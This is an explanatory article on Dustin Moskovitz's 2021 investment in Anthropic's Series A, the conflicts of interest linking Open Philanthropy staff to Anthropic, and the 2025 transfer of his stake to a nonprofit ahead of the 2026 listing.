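# Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic's 2021 Series A

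## The 2021 funding round and the reasons given for investing

Dustin Moskovitz is an American entrepreneur who co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give money away through their foundation, Good Ventures. It provides most of the money for grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. In May 2021 Moskovitz also became a shareholder in Anthropic, which builds such systems.

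Anthropic was then a few months old. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of research, started it with his sister Daniela, who had been vice-president of safety and policy there. At least nine more OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Waters and Kruppa (2021), in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, traced the break to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. Early in 2021 Dario Amodei went looking for investors. One of the people he approached was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype and who had paid for AI safety projects for years, as Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) recounts. (The title means "How Anthropic made one of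 its first investors a billionaire".)

### The round

On 28 May 2021, Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million in its Series A, the company's first large sale of shares to outside investors (Anthropic, 2021). Tallinn led the round. The other participants were James McClave, Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum), former Google head Eric Schmidt and unnamed "others".

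The company said it would spend the money on computationally intensive research to build large AI systems that are steerable, robust and interpretable, meaning that people can work out what goes on inside them. Dario Amodei said the goal was research that would "let us build more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", which the company would then deploy for people's benefit. He expected the company to concentrate on research at first. Anthropic therefore told the investors of May 2021 that their money would fund more capable systems as well as safer ones.

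Moskovitz invested as an individual. Open Philanthropy did not invest, and neither it nor Good Ventures is on Anthropic's list of investors. This is easy to confuse because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant in 2017, but a grant doesn't give the donor shares.

The terms look like ordinary venture capital. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a data page from a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists the sale as 48,574,420 preferred shares at $2.57 each, or $124.62 million. If the company was sold or wound up, a holder could either take back the purchase price before ordinary shareholders were paid or convert each preferred share into one ordinary share and take a proportional cut. The shares also carried a 6% dividend, which did not accumulate if the company skipped it. None of the terms Forge lists concerns safety.

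Forge's list of participants is less trustworthy than its share counts. The list is much longer than Anthropic's, includes start-up investors such as Y Combinator and SOSV, and lists "James Mcclave" and "Jim Mcclave" as two people.

### How much of the company Moskovitz could have bought

The size of Moskovitz's cheque is not public, and the estimates on wikis are guesses. It is still possible to put limits on it.

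An investor's stake just after a round is the amount invested divided by the post-money valuation, which is the company's value including the new money. The valuation usually given for Anthropic's Series A is $550 million, while Forge estimates $623 million from the company's certificates of incorporation. Anthropic has confirmed neither figure. The whole round bought about 22.5% of the company at the first valuation, or about 20% at the second. Moskovitz held only part of the round, so his stake was smaller than either percentage.

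The amount left for Moskovitz and the other investors depends on how much Tallinn invested. According to a guide for venture investors cited in Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), a lead investor usually takes 30% to 80% of a round. If this rule of thumb about other companies held for Anthropic, everyone except Tallinn invested between $25 million and $87 million combined. If Tallinn, as lead, invested the most, Moskovitz invested less than half the total.

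| Cheque | Stake at $550 million | Stake at Forge's $623 million |
|---|---|---|
| $124 million (the whole round) | 22.5% | 20% |
| $87 million (all but a lead with 30%) | 15.8% | 14% |
| $62 million (half the round) | 11.3% | 10% |
| $25 million (all but a lead with 80%) | 4.5% | 4% |
| $10 million | 1.8% | 1.6% |

The investment also has a rough minimum, because the New York Times reported in November 2026 that the stake would be worth "billions of dollars" (reproduced in Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). If "billions" means at least $2 billion, the stake would be at least 3.4 million shares or so at $589.01 each, Forge's price for the May 2026 funding round. Those shares would have cost about $8.7 million in 2021. The minimum would be lower if the shares were worth more by November, or if Moskovitz bought some of them in a later round.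 The public record is consistent with an investment of between several million dollars and about $60 million, or a stake of between 1% and 11%, but it doesn't support a more exact estimate.

### Moskovitz's own explanation

Anthropic's announcement included no comment from any investor. Moskovitz gave his fullest early account of his motives in October 2023, in a statement to Politico for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He said his goal in investing "stems from the exact same place as our non-profit work", which he described as dealing with the safety and security problems of transformative AI as it comes to market. He argued that strategic investments can draw attention to those problems and help make progress on them, and he pledged that any monetary returns "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work".

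The statement came more than two years after the purchase, in reply to a reporter asking about Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. By then, according to Forge, Anthropic's share price had risen more than fourfold, to $11.23 in the May 2023 round. The statement is therefore weak evidence of what Moskovitz was thinking in 2021. His wealth is somewhat better evidence that he was not investing for the money. Politico put it at nearly $19 billion, and half of the Series A would have been about a third of one percent of that.

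The pledge is also loosely worded. "Philanthropic work" covers everything Moskovitz and Tuna fund, including but not limited to AI safety. The statement included no date for selling the shares or details about who would hold them until then.

### Investing in an AI company for the sake of safety

Moskovitz's few sentences are part of a more general argument that Tallinn has defended at greater length. According to this argument, an investor who cares about safety can push the company towards caution. The investment would not speed anything up, because the company would have found the money elsewhere, and the profits could pay for safety work.

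Years after the round, Tallinn told a critic of the investment online that his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the returns on AI safety. He said that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had similar policies, though Moskovitz may not have reasoned the same way. Tallinn said he was open to improving the policy, but he wanted any improvement to account for his views that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, that he gives away more when he is richer, and that his giving matters more if AI advances faster.

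Most of the argument depends on whether others would have funded Anthropic. The critic first said that Anthropic would have struggled to start without Tallinn and Moskovitz, and that people worried about AI risk should have coordinated to keep another such company from starting. Tallinn thinks that in most alternative histories venture capitalists fund Anthropic from the start, as they did several other OpenAI offshoots. He thinks the founders could have raised the same sum without him and Moskovitz, perhaps at a better valuation, but he suspects they did not want venture capital's profit motive to weigh heavily on their early strategy. After Tallinn's reply, the critic largely conceded the point about money.

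Anj Midha, an early Anthropic investor, remembers the fundraising very differently from Tallinn. 20VC's page for a podcast interview with him, *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), says that 21 of 22 venture capitalists turned the company down. According to Podcast Digest's summary of the episode, *The Early Days of Anthropic*, Midha had introduced the founders to these investors, who asked what GPT-3 was. (GPT-3 was OpenAI's 2020 large language model, which Anthropic's team had worked on.) Midha benefits from a story in which he saw what nearly everyone else missed, and he was telling it five years later. But Tallinn also has an interest in his account, since it implies that his own money did no harm.

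The later rounds don't show whether the founders were keeping venture capitalists out or venture capitalists were staying away. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's next round, which raised $580 million. The company named five other participants, including Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research again, but neither Moskovitz nor any venture capital firm, which is consistent with either explanation. The first clear sign of a venture firm in the lead is from 2023, when Spark Capital led a $300 million investment that valued Anthropic at $4.1 billion before the new money, as Clark reports in *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation*. By then, ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had made language models widely known.

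This part of the argument can be checked, at least in principle, because the founders know whether they turned down offers in the spring of 2021, and on what terms. Tallinn is right if they had a comparable offer; otherwise, he and Moskovitz deserve more of the credit or blame for Anthropic's existence.

The two investors' defences are also in tension. Tallinn's is strongest if his money made no difference to whether Anthropic got started, but Moskovitz's claim that strategic investments help to make progress on safety requires the money to have made some difference. The defences can both hold only if it mattered who invested, which is a question of influence.

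Moskovitz had less influence over Anthropic than venture investors usually have over a start-up. He was a board observer, who may attend meetings but has no vote. According to Fan and Nguyen, venture investors insist on board seats, often hold most of the votes between them, and can use the board to hire and fire senior managers and approve budgets.

Keeping the shares did not promise much power later either. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes a trust that elects a majority of the directors and has no financial interest in the company. On most other matters, a single share held by a company of the co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote, enough to outvote all the other shareholders combined. These rules date from the listing and are little guide to 2021, but under them an early investor can now influence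 the company only through persuasion.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether investors persuaded the company in private. Good evidence would be a decision that changed because an investor objected, but neither Moskovitz in his 2023 statement nor Tallinn in his exchange gave an example. Tallinn's guess about the founders implies a more believable benefit, which is that safety-minded shareholders left the company alone in its first two years, when others might have pressed it for revenue. If so, that benefit had mostly ended by 2023.

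A Series A share rose about 230-fold in five years, based on Forge's prices. Tallinn's point about faster worlds also implies that AI shares work as a hedge. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a dollar of safety grants does two units of good if progress is fast and one if it is slow. A donor who keeps $100 in cash can expect to do 150 units of good (half of 200 plus half of 100). If the donor instead spends the $100 on AI shares that pay $200 if progress is fast and nothing if it is slow, the expected payout is still $100, but the expected good rises to 200 units (half of 400) because the money is available when it is most useful.

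The calculation assumes that buying the shares does not make fast progress more likely. That is nearly true of shares bought from another investor on a stock exchange, because the company gets none of the money. In a Series A, the company gets all of it, and Anthropic spends it on training large models. Hedging is therefore a good reason to own AI shares but a much weaker reason to buy them from a new AI company, unless someone else would have bought them anyway.

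Spending the profits also takes time. The critic asked why evaluators in Tallinn's main grant programme had been unable to make some of the grants they wanted to make in certain rounds. Tallinn attributed this partly to liquidity, since shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash. Grant records should show how much money eventually reaches safety groups, so this is the easiest part of the argument to check. It is harder to judge whether that money outweighs the extra competition that the investment encouraged. Tallinn acknowledged that he could not even be sure whether the overall effect was positive or negative.

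### What an investment signals

The critic's other objection is that investing in an AI company looks like an endorsement of its existence, and may make it socially harder for the investor to criticise the company in public later. This objection applies regardless of where the money would otherwise have come from. As a remedy, the critic suggested that investors with doubts publish them before investing, so that engineers thinking of joining know what to watch for and executives have stated concerns to answer.

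Tallinn agreed that investing in Anthropic could signal approval of it. This worry had given him pause, and it was the main reason another potential investor stayed out. Around the time of the deal, he discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on the danger of extinction from AI. He invested anyway, and he does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined. He also thought it plausible, though he was unsure, that pointing to "aligned" investors had helped Anthropic with its early recruiting. Venture capitalists could have replaced the $124 million, but their investment would not have shown worried researchers that people who feared AI had examined the company and backed it.

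He did not take up the idea of publishing doubts in advance. Moskovitz is a counterexample to the claim that investors fall silent. In November 2026 he publicly called on Anthropic to slow down, though by then he and Tuna had given their shares away.

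## The ties between funder and company, and the first dispute, 2017 to 2024

Moskovitz's shares were one of several links between Anthropic and the people who gave away his money. The oldest links date from 2017, when some of the company's future founders worked at OpenAI.

### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it had recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the work the money paid for. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Moskovitz's later case for "strategic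 investments" relies on a similar bet that a safety funder can do more good if it is close to an AI developer than if it keeps its distance.

The grant page ends with two sentences of "relationship disclosures". Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Dario's sister Daniela.

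That disclosure is frank, but it raises doubts about the argument earlier on the page. Open Philanthropy had judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the most suitable AI companies to work with, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". At least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. The page doesn't list the other advisers or explain whether Amodei and Christiano advised on this question.

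Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021. One of Open Philanthropy's tests for the partnership was whether it changed what OpenAI did in concrete ways. The fullest account of whether it did comes from a commenter in a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. The commenter said Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but named no decision that Karnofsky changed and said that influence on a board is hard to establish. The commenter was more confident that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, and thought it would just have had to raise money sooner.

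### Disclosure after August 2017

Five months after publishing the OpenAI page, Open Philanthropy generally stopped including such disclosures in its grant write-ups. It also took most of the old ones off its website. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* attributes the change to concern for the privacy of staff and grantees and to new thinking about what is important to share. A few disclosures, including the OpenAI one, stayed up, either because people had already discussed them in public or because readers needed them to understand a grant.

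Grant investigators, the staff who examine a possible grant, still had to report relevant relationships to the people who approved it. According to a summary of the conflict-of-interest rules that Open Philanthropy had online in 2025, investigators list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that could overlap with their grants, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decides which conflicts are serious enough to need action. It can have the investigator tell the other approvers, ask an independent reviewer to evaluate the grant, or remove the investigator from the decision. The choice depends partly on whether anyone else is available to do the work.

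There is no public record of anyone at Open Philanthropy recusing themselves from a decision because of Anthropic. That is weak evidence either way, since Open Philanthropy handles conflicts of interest internally. An outsider who read every grant page published after August 2017 could not tell a grant with no conflict from one where staff had disclosed a conflict and dealt with it.

The rules also fit the Anthropic case poorly. The summary covers team members' interests, but not the investments of the donors who supply the money. One of its examples of a conflict is a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee, but Anthropic raised its money from investors rather than through grants. The harder cases were grants to other organisations whose work could help or hurt Anthropic without any money going to it, such as a think tank that proposes rules for AI companies.

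### Karnofsky's position

Daniela Amodei became Anthropic's president when the company started. Her husband, Karnofsky, was running Open Philanthropy, and from mid-2021 he was co-chief executive with Alexander Berger. Open Philanthropy therefore had a chief executive married to the president of a company that its main donor partly owned.

Karnofsky was open about this. In February 2023 he announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he would work on safety standards, meaning documented expectations that AI companies won't build or release systems that are too dangerous. A reader asked how he would handle his conflicts of interest, given that Open Philanthropy had stopped publishing them. Karnofsky replied below the post on 22 March that his wife had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic shares but none of her OpenAI shares, and that the pledge was not legally binding.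 He said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict. He also thought he might have to limit himself to giving advice or stop working on standards entirely.

In July 2023 Berger became sole chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky stayed on in a new role as director of AI strategy (Karnofsky 2023, *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*). The change took Karnofsky out of general management, but he now worked only on AI, and the standards he was helping to design would apply to companies like his wife's.

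### Anthropic's board

A second Open Philanthropy staff member had a formal role at Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, was one of the company's four directors in 2023. A Vox article from July of that year, quoted in *Anthropic Observations*, describes him as representing the Series A shareholders. The other directors were Dario Amodei; Daniela Amodei, who represented the ordinary shareholders; and Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital.

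Muehlhauser represented shareholders including Moskovitz, who was also the main source of the money Muehlhauser recommended for grants. It is not public whether Moskovitz proposed him for the seat. One forum commenter had a "weak impression" that Open Philanthropy had the right to fill it. Open Philanthropy owned no shares, so any such right would presumably have come from an agreement with shareholders.

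As a director, Muehlhauser owed loyalty to Anthropic and had to keep its secrets, but his day job was to fund people who worked out how governments should regulate Anthropic and its rivals. He would have faced this problem whether or not he owned shares.

Moskovitz was a board observer, though the dates are not public. Politico's October 2023 list of the ties between his philanthropy and the AI companies includes his investment and Muehlhauser's seat, but not the observer role. An observer can learn a great deal about a company's plans and generally owes it fewer duties than a director does. The *Conflict of Interest Policy* of Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, because of confidentiality and the duty of loyalty, and suggests that they consider becoming observers instead. This advice deals with a director's divided loyalties,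 but would not deal with the conflict of interest of an observer who owns shares in the company, as Moskovitz did.

### Politico's investigation

Until the autumn of 2023, public discussion of these ties came mostly from readers of effective altruism forums. (Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good.) In October, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* presented the ties as a problem for Congress.

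Much of the article is about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology specialists, called fellows, while they work in government and at think tanks. US law allows this. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. The three senators leading the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who with Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

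Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was particularly worried about licensing. She argued that only some companies would be able to meet the requirements, so experts funded by Open Philanthropy could end up entrenching the leading ones, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the rules would have the opposite effect. He wrote that rules for the most capable models would impose costs specifically on companies with vast resources and give smaller companies an advantage, because their less dangerous systems would be exempt.

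Levine and Raji can both be right, because they have different competitors in mind. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year. A company that stays below the threshold pays nothing and gains on its larger rivals, as Levine says. But a company that wants to catch up with those rivals has to cross the threshold, and the licence would take 20% of a challenger's $100 million annual budget, compared with 1% of an established developer's $2 billion. Anthropic was already building frontier models in 2023, so it would have paid for a licence but also had some protection from newcomers. The net effect on the value of its shares is not obvious.

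Anthropic's behaviour is some evidence against Raji's worry. Jack Clark, a co-founder, had tweeted in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". A single tweet doesn't show what a company lobbies for, and Anthropic declined to comment on the record about its policy goals. Still, anyone who suspects that licensing was a favour to Anthropic has to explain why a founder publicly opposed it. The suspicion fits OpenAI better, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing.

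Politico had better evidence that experts at organisations funded by Open Philanthropy were promoting licensing, though most of it concerns the think tank RAND and not Horizon. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, circulated a detailed licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. That month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risk. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also recommended licensing to Congress, and in September he joined the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors. RAND said that its funders had no influence on its conclusions and that Matheny had no financial interest as a trustee.

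The ethics specialists objected to the arrangement itself, regardless of who would gain from licensing. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called it a conflict of interest. He said that congressional fellows should not work on issues where the organisation paying for them has policy interests, or draft laws from which its backers could conceivably profit. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the ties, and he wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

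Levine answered that it was "misguided" to think that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees had financial motives. He added that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 complicates this a little. According to the document, the fellowship would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but it also valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

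Levine may well have been right about motives, given Moskovitz's pledge about his returns, but a conflict of interest does not require a bad motive. Moskovitz owned shares in a company whose regulation was the subject of work he paid for. The policy summary that Open Philanthropy later had online covers perceived conflicts as well as actual ones, and by that standard Stretton had a point. Levine's assurance about Muehlhauser's finances did not address Muehlhauser's problem, which was divided loyalty.

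Politico did not show that the conflict changed any bill. Blumenthal's office refused to say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Martin Heinrich's office said that the senator made the policy decisions and that senior aides supervised his fellow.

Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had a broader worry that would apply even if licensing hurt Anthropic. They thought that talk of distant catastrophe would distract Congress from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and invasions of privacy. AI companies would then benefit from the lack of rules against those harms. Levine replied that many of Open Philanthropy's policy grantees did not particularly share its concern about catastrophic risks. It is hard to test whether such talk distracted Congress, because that depends on what Congress would have done otherwise.

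### The departures

Over the next year, three of the people in Politico's account gave up one of their two roles. Matheny left Anthropic's trust in December 2023 to avoid any conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a company notice quoted below Stein-Perlman (2024), *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he explained that he no longer did much grantmaking but that people were still confused about this. He wanted to get away from the power a funder has over the people around him. He also wanted to make clearer, for Open Philanthropy's sake, that he no longer had a say over its grants, particularly because his wife was president of a major AI company.

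The move ended Karnofsky's authority over grants as a member of staff. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being and kept working on the same questions about AI risk. A reader, Adam Scholl, objected that the conflict of interest seemed more alarming if Karnofsky was now going to influence national policy, since he might be among those who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development.

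Karnofsky answered two weeks later that his wife did not plan to sell or give away all her shares. He wrote that this was her decision and that the shares carried important voting rights. He also doubted that selling them would make much difference, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to Anthropic's president, with or without the shares. He noted that he had publicly said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and he believed that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares if it affected them at all. Readers would have to judge his arguments with the conflict in mind.

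Muehlhauser then left Anthropic's board in May. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* mentions his exit in one sentence and attributes it to his wish to focus on Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser, who ran the AI policy grants, explained more specifically that the seat conflicted with his work at Open Philanthropy and with its policy advocacy. He had come to agree, at least about his own position, that the two roles were incompatible.

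Some people who worried about AI risk thought he should have kept his seat on Anthropic's board and given up grantmaking instead. They considered the board vote more valuable and argued that Open Philanthropy could easily have found a replacement with similar views. The loss was probably small, because the trust was due to take control of the seat that July. His resignation ended his own divided loyalties but did not affect Moskovitz's shares.

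Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire but confirmed it to reporters after he updated his LinkedIn profile, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). He works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of increasingly powerful models. The job made his position easier to understand, since few people expect an employee to judge his employer neutrally. It also meant that a founder of Open Philanthropy was helping to write the safety rules of a company in which Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested.

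The date he left Open Philanthropy's board is less clear. A mid-2025 copy of Wikipedia's *Open Philanthropy* article still lists him as a member, but such lists are often out of date. If this one was accurate, an Anthropic employee was helping to govern the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

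## The transfer of the stake and the 2026 stock market listing

Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their Anthropic shares around the time Karnofsky joined the company. The date and the reason became public only in November 2026, in the New York Times story that Matrice Jacobine reproduced. Mike Levine, now speaking for the couple, told the newspaper that they had moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not personally profit from selling it on the public market. He declined to name the nonprofit.

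### The date and the $500 million figure

Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* instead dates the transfer to November 2025 and describes it as a $500 million portion of a larger stake. The wiki cites a Fortune profile published on 10 November 2025, Coacci's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*. Coacci mentions, in a list of the couple's AI donations, that they moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into "a nonprofit vehicle to reinvest its returns". She doesn't date the transfer or say that the stake was part of a larger one. The wiki's editors probably mistook the month of the article for the month of the transfer.

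Levine speaks for the donors, so early 2025 is the more reliable date for the transfer. The Times refers to "their Anthropic stake", which suggests they gave away all of it. Keeping a large part would also have defeated the purpose Levine described.

The $500 million figure has no first-hand source. Coacci doesn't attribute it to anyone, and the Times story says only that Moskovitz's stake would now be worth billions. $500 million is also the amount FTX invested in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025), so the two stakes are easy to confuse. FTX's stake went to repay its customers.

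### Who might hold the shares

One critic of the couple's AI funding has named their private foundation, Good Ventures Foundation, as the holder of the stake, but this has not been confirmed. The foundation's tax return, Form 990-PF, could settle the question, and US law requires private foundations to show their returns to anyone who asks. A gift in early 2025 would fall in the return for the year to June 2025. In January 2026, the latest return on ProPublica's page *Good Ventures Foundation* was still the one for the year to June 2024. With the usual extension, the next return was due in May 2026.

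The useful parts of the return are the attached lists of donated property and of the shares the foundation owns. Another $500 million would not stand out in the total on the front, because the foundation received $170 million in gifts in the year to June 2022, $1.9 billion the next year and $801 million the year after that.

If Good Ventures Foundation is the holder, Levine's refusal to name it did little to protect privacy. That is a small reason to suspect that the holder is instead a public charity or advocacy group, which, unlike Good Ventures, can keep its donors' names out of its published returns. But spokesmen decline such questions for many reasons.

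Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two agreements in Anthropic's listing documents that permanently give Dario Amodei the votes of charitable shareholders. Nothing ties either agreement to Moskovitz, and they probably don't cover his stake. According to FutureSearch, which estimates the fortunes of people in AI, one holding that Amodei votes this way is 4.6 million shares in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose donor recommends the grants. Those shares were worth about $450 million at the end of the first day of trading. A stake worth $500 million in early 2025 would have been worth several billion by then, so this holding cannot be all of Moskovitz's stake.

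### What the gift changed

In 2023 Moskovitz promised to put any returns into philanthropy, but he could have changed his mind. The couple cannot take back shares they have given to a charity, and a rise in Anthropic's share price no longer makes them richer. They also avoid tax on the shares' gain since 2021.

How much control Moskovitz and Tuna gave up depends on which nonprofit holds the shares. If it is a private foundation and they sit on its board, they can still help decide when it sells the shares and which causes get the money. They would have a majority if the holder is Good Ventures Foundation, where they were two of the three directors in the year to June 2024, with Tuna as president and Moskovitz as secretary and treasurer. The law would stop the foundation from selling the shares back to them or spending the proceeds for their benefit. It would not normally force a sale, because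 a foundation and its insiders may together own up to 20% of a company's voting shares.

The charity that runs a donor-advised fund owns the shares and makes the final decisions about them, though it usually follows the donor's advice. The couple would have given up the most control by choosing an independent charity where they had no board seat and no agreement about the money. An advocacy nonprofit could spend the proceeds on lobbying, and its donors could still control it.

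The tax deduction also depends on the type of recipient. Donors who give private-company shares to a private foundation can generally deduct only what they paid for them, which here would be a small fraction of $500 million. A gift to a public charity can be deducted at full market value, while a gift to an advocacy group is usually not deductible. Once a company is listed, donors to private foundations can often deduct the market value as well. If the holder is a private foundation, the couple gave at a poor time for their own taxes, which fits Levine's account of their motive.

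None of these arrangements removes the institutional side of the conflict of interest. If the couple direct the proceeds, they have more to give away when Anthropic's shares rise and less when regulation or a slowdown lowers the share price. Someone who cares mainly about philanthropy could feel that incentive almost as strongly as someone who cares about money. The gift addresses the suspicion that Moskovitz funds AI policy work to enrich himself, but it does much less to address the worry that he now has a philanthropic reason to want Anthropic to do well.

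### How much the stake became worth

If the $500 million was the stake's value at Anthropic's March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion, the stake was then about 0.8% of the company. At the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, the same share would be worth about $7.8 billion.

That figure is too high because it ignores the many new shares Anthropic issued in between, which reduced existing holders' percentages. Counting shares avoids the problem. Forge lists a price of $56.09 a share for March 2025, so $500 million would have been about 8.9 million shares. At the May 2026 price of $589.01, they would be worth about $5.3 billion, or a little over 0.5% of the company. Forge lists the same $56.09 for shares Amazon bought in November 2024, so the estimate is about the same whether the couple gave their shares just before the March round or just after.

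Dilution was this heavy partly because many of the new shares were cheap. According to Forge's figures, Anthropic issued about 163 million of the 264 million new shares in the May 2026 round at $20.93 or $50.48, less than a tenth of the headline price. This was probably because large backers held notes that converted into shares on terms agreed years earlier.

The bigger uncertainty is which valuation the $500 million is based on. The figure may be based on a price from 2024 or on a valuation from the autumn of 2025, when Coacci was writing. The table shows what each possibility implies.

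| Valuation behind the $500 million | Stake at that time | Value in May 2026, ignoring dilution | Value in May 2026, by share price | Value on 20 November 2026 | Cost at the Series A price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18.4 billion (March 2024) | 2.7% | $26.2 billion | $9.8 billion | $14.8 billion | $43 million |
| $61.5 billion (March 2025) | 0.8% | $7.8 billion | $5.3 billion | $7.9 billion | $23 million |
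| $183 billion (September 2025) | 0.3% | $2.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $3.2 billion | $9 million |

The November column assumes that Anthropic split each share into ten before the listing. FutureSearch's figures imply such a split, because FutureSearch gives the first day's closing price of $97.17 as 1.65 times the May price.

All three rows fit the Times's "billions", and their original costs fall within the range allowed by the size of the 2021 round. The middle row is the best supported because it matches the date Levine gave. But an appraiser might have discounted the shares because they were hard to sell. With a 20% discount, a stake appraised at $500 million would have contained a quarter more shares, and every later value in that row would be a quarter higher. The last column also assumes that Moskovitz bought all his shares in the Series A. Forge lists him among the May 2023 investors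 too, but its investor lists are unreliable.

Longterm Wiki estimates that Moskovitz owned 0.8% to 2.5% of Anthropic, a stake it values at $4.8 billion to $14.9 billion. It bases this on a $595 billion valuation for the Series G, which it dates to March 2026. Forge dates that round to February and lists the valuation as $380 billion.

If Good Ventures Foundation holds the shares, the $7.9 billion value in the middle row would roughly double its assets, which were also $7.9 billion in June 2024. Private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. For the Anthropic shares alone, that would be nearly $400 million, slightly more than the $377 million the foundation spent on charity in the year to June 2024.

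### What Anthropic had to disclose

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June 2026, announced the submission that day (Anthropic, 2026), and filed the public version on 26 October. US rules require a prospectus to identify only some of a company's owners. It has to list the holdings of directors, top executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and to name existing shareholders who sell in the offering.

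Moskovitz was neither a director nor an executive, and a board observer doesn't count as either. He and the nonprofit were also far below the 5% threshold. No investor could have reached it with Series A shares alone, because the whole round came to 48.6 million shares, which by May 2026 was about 3% of the company and perhaps 4% of the voting shares. With Anthropic worth $1.5 trillion, an investor could own around $50 billion of its voting stock without appearing in the list of large holders.

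If the nonprofit had sold shares in the offering, it would have had to appear among the selling shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states on its cover that selling shareholders would take part. According to FutureSearch, each of the seven co-founders sold 3.4 million shares at $83, or just under $2 billion altogether. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the total paid to existing shareholders at about $2 billion. The founders' sales therefore account for nearly all of that total, and the nonprofit sold little or nothing in the offering.

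The nonprofit's name could still appear in the investors' rights agreement, one of the exhibits that Rijo describes. Such agreements often have a list of the investors attached, though companies may leave it out. The listing also creates a disclosure duty, because institutions that manage more than $100 million of listed US shares generally have to report them every quarter. Reports for the end of 2026 are due in mid-February 2027. If an outside firm manages the nonprofit's money, however, the Anthropic shares might not be shown separately from that firm's total.

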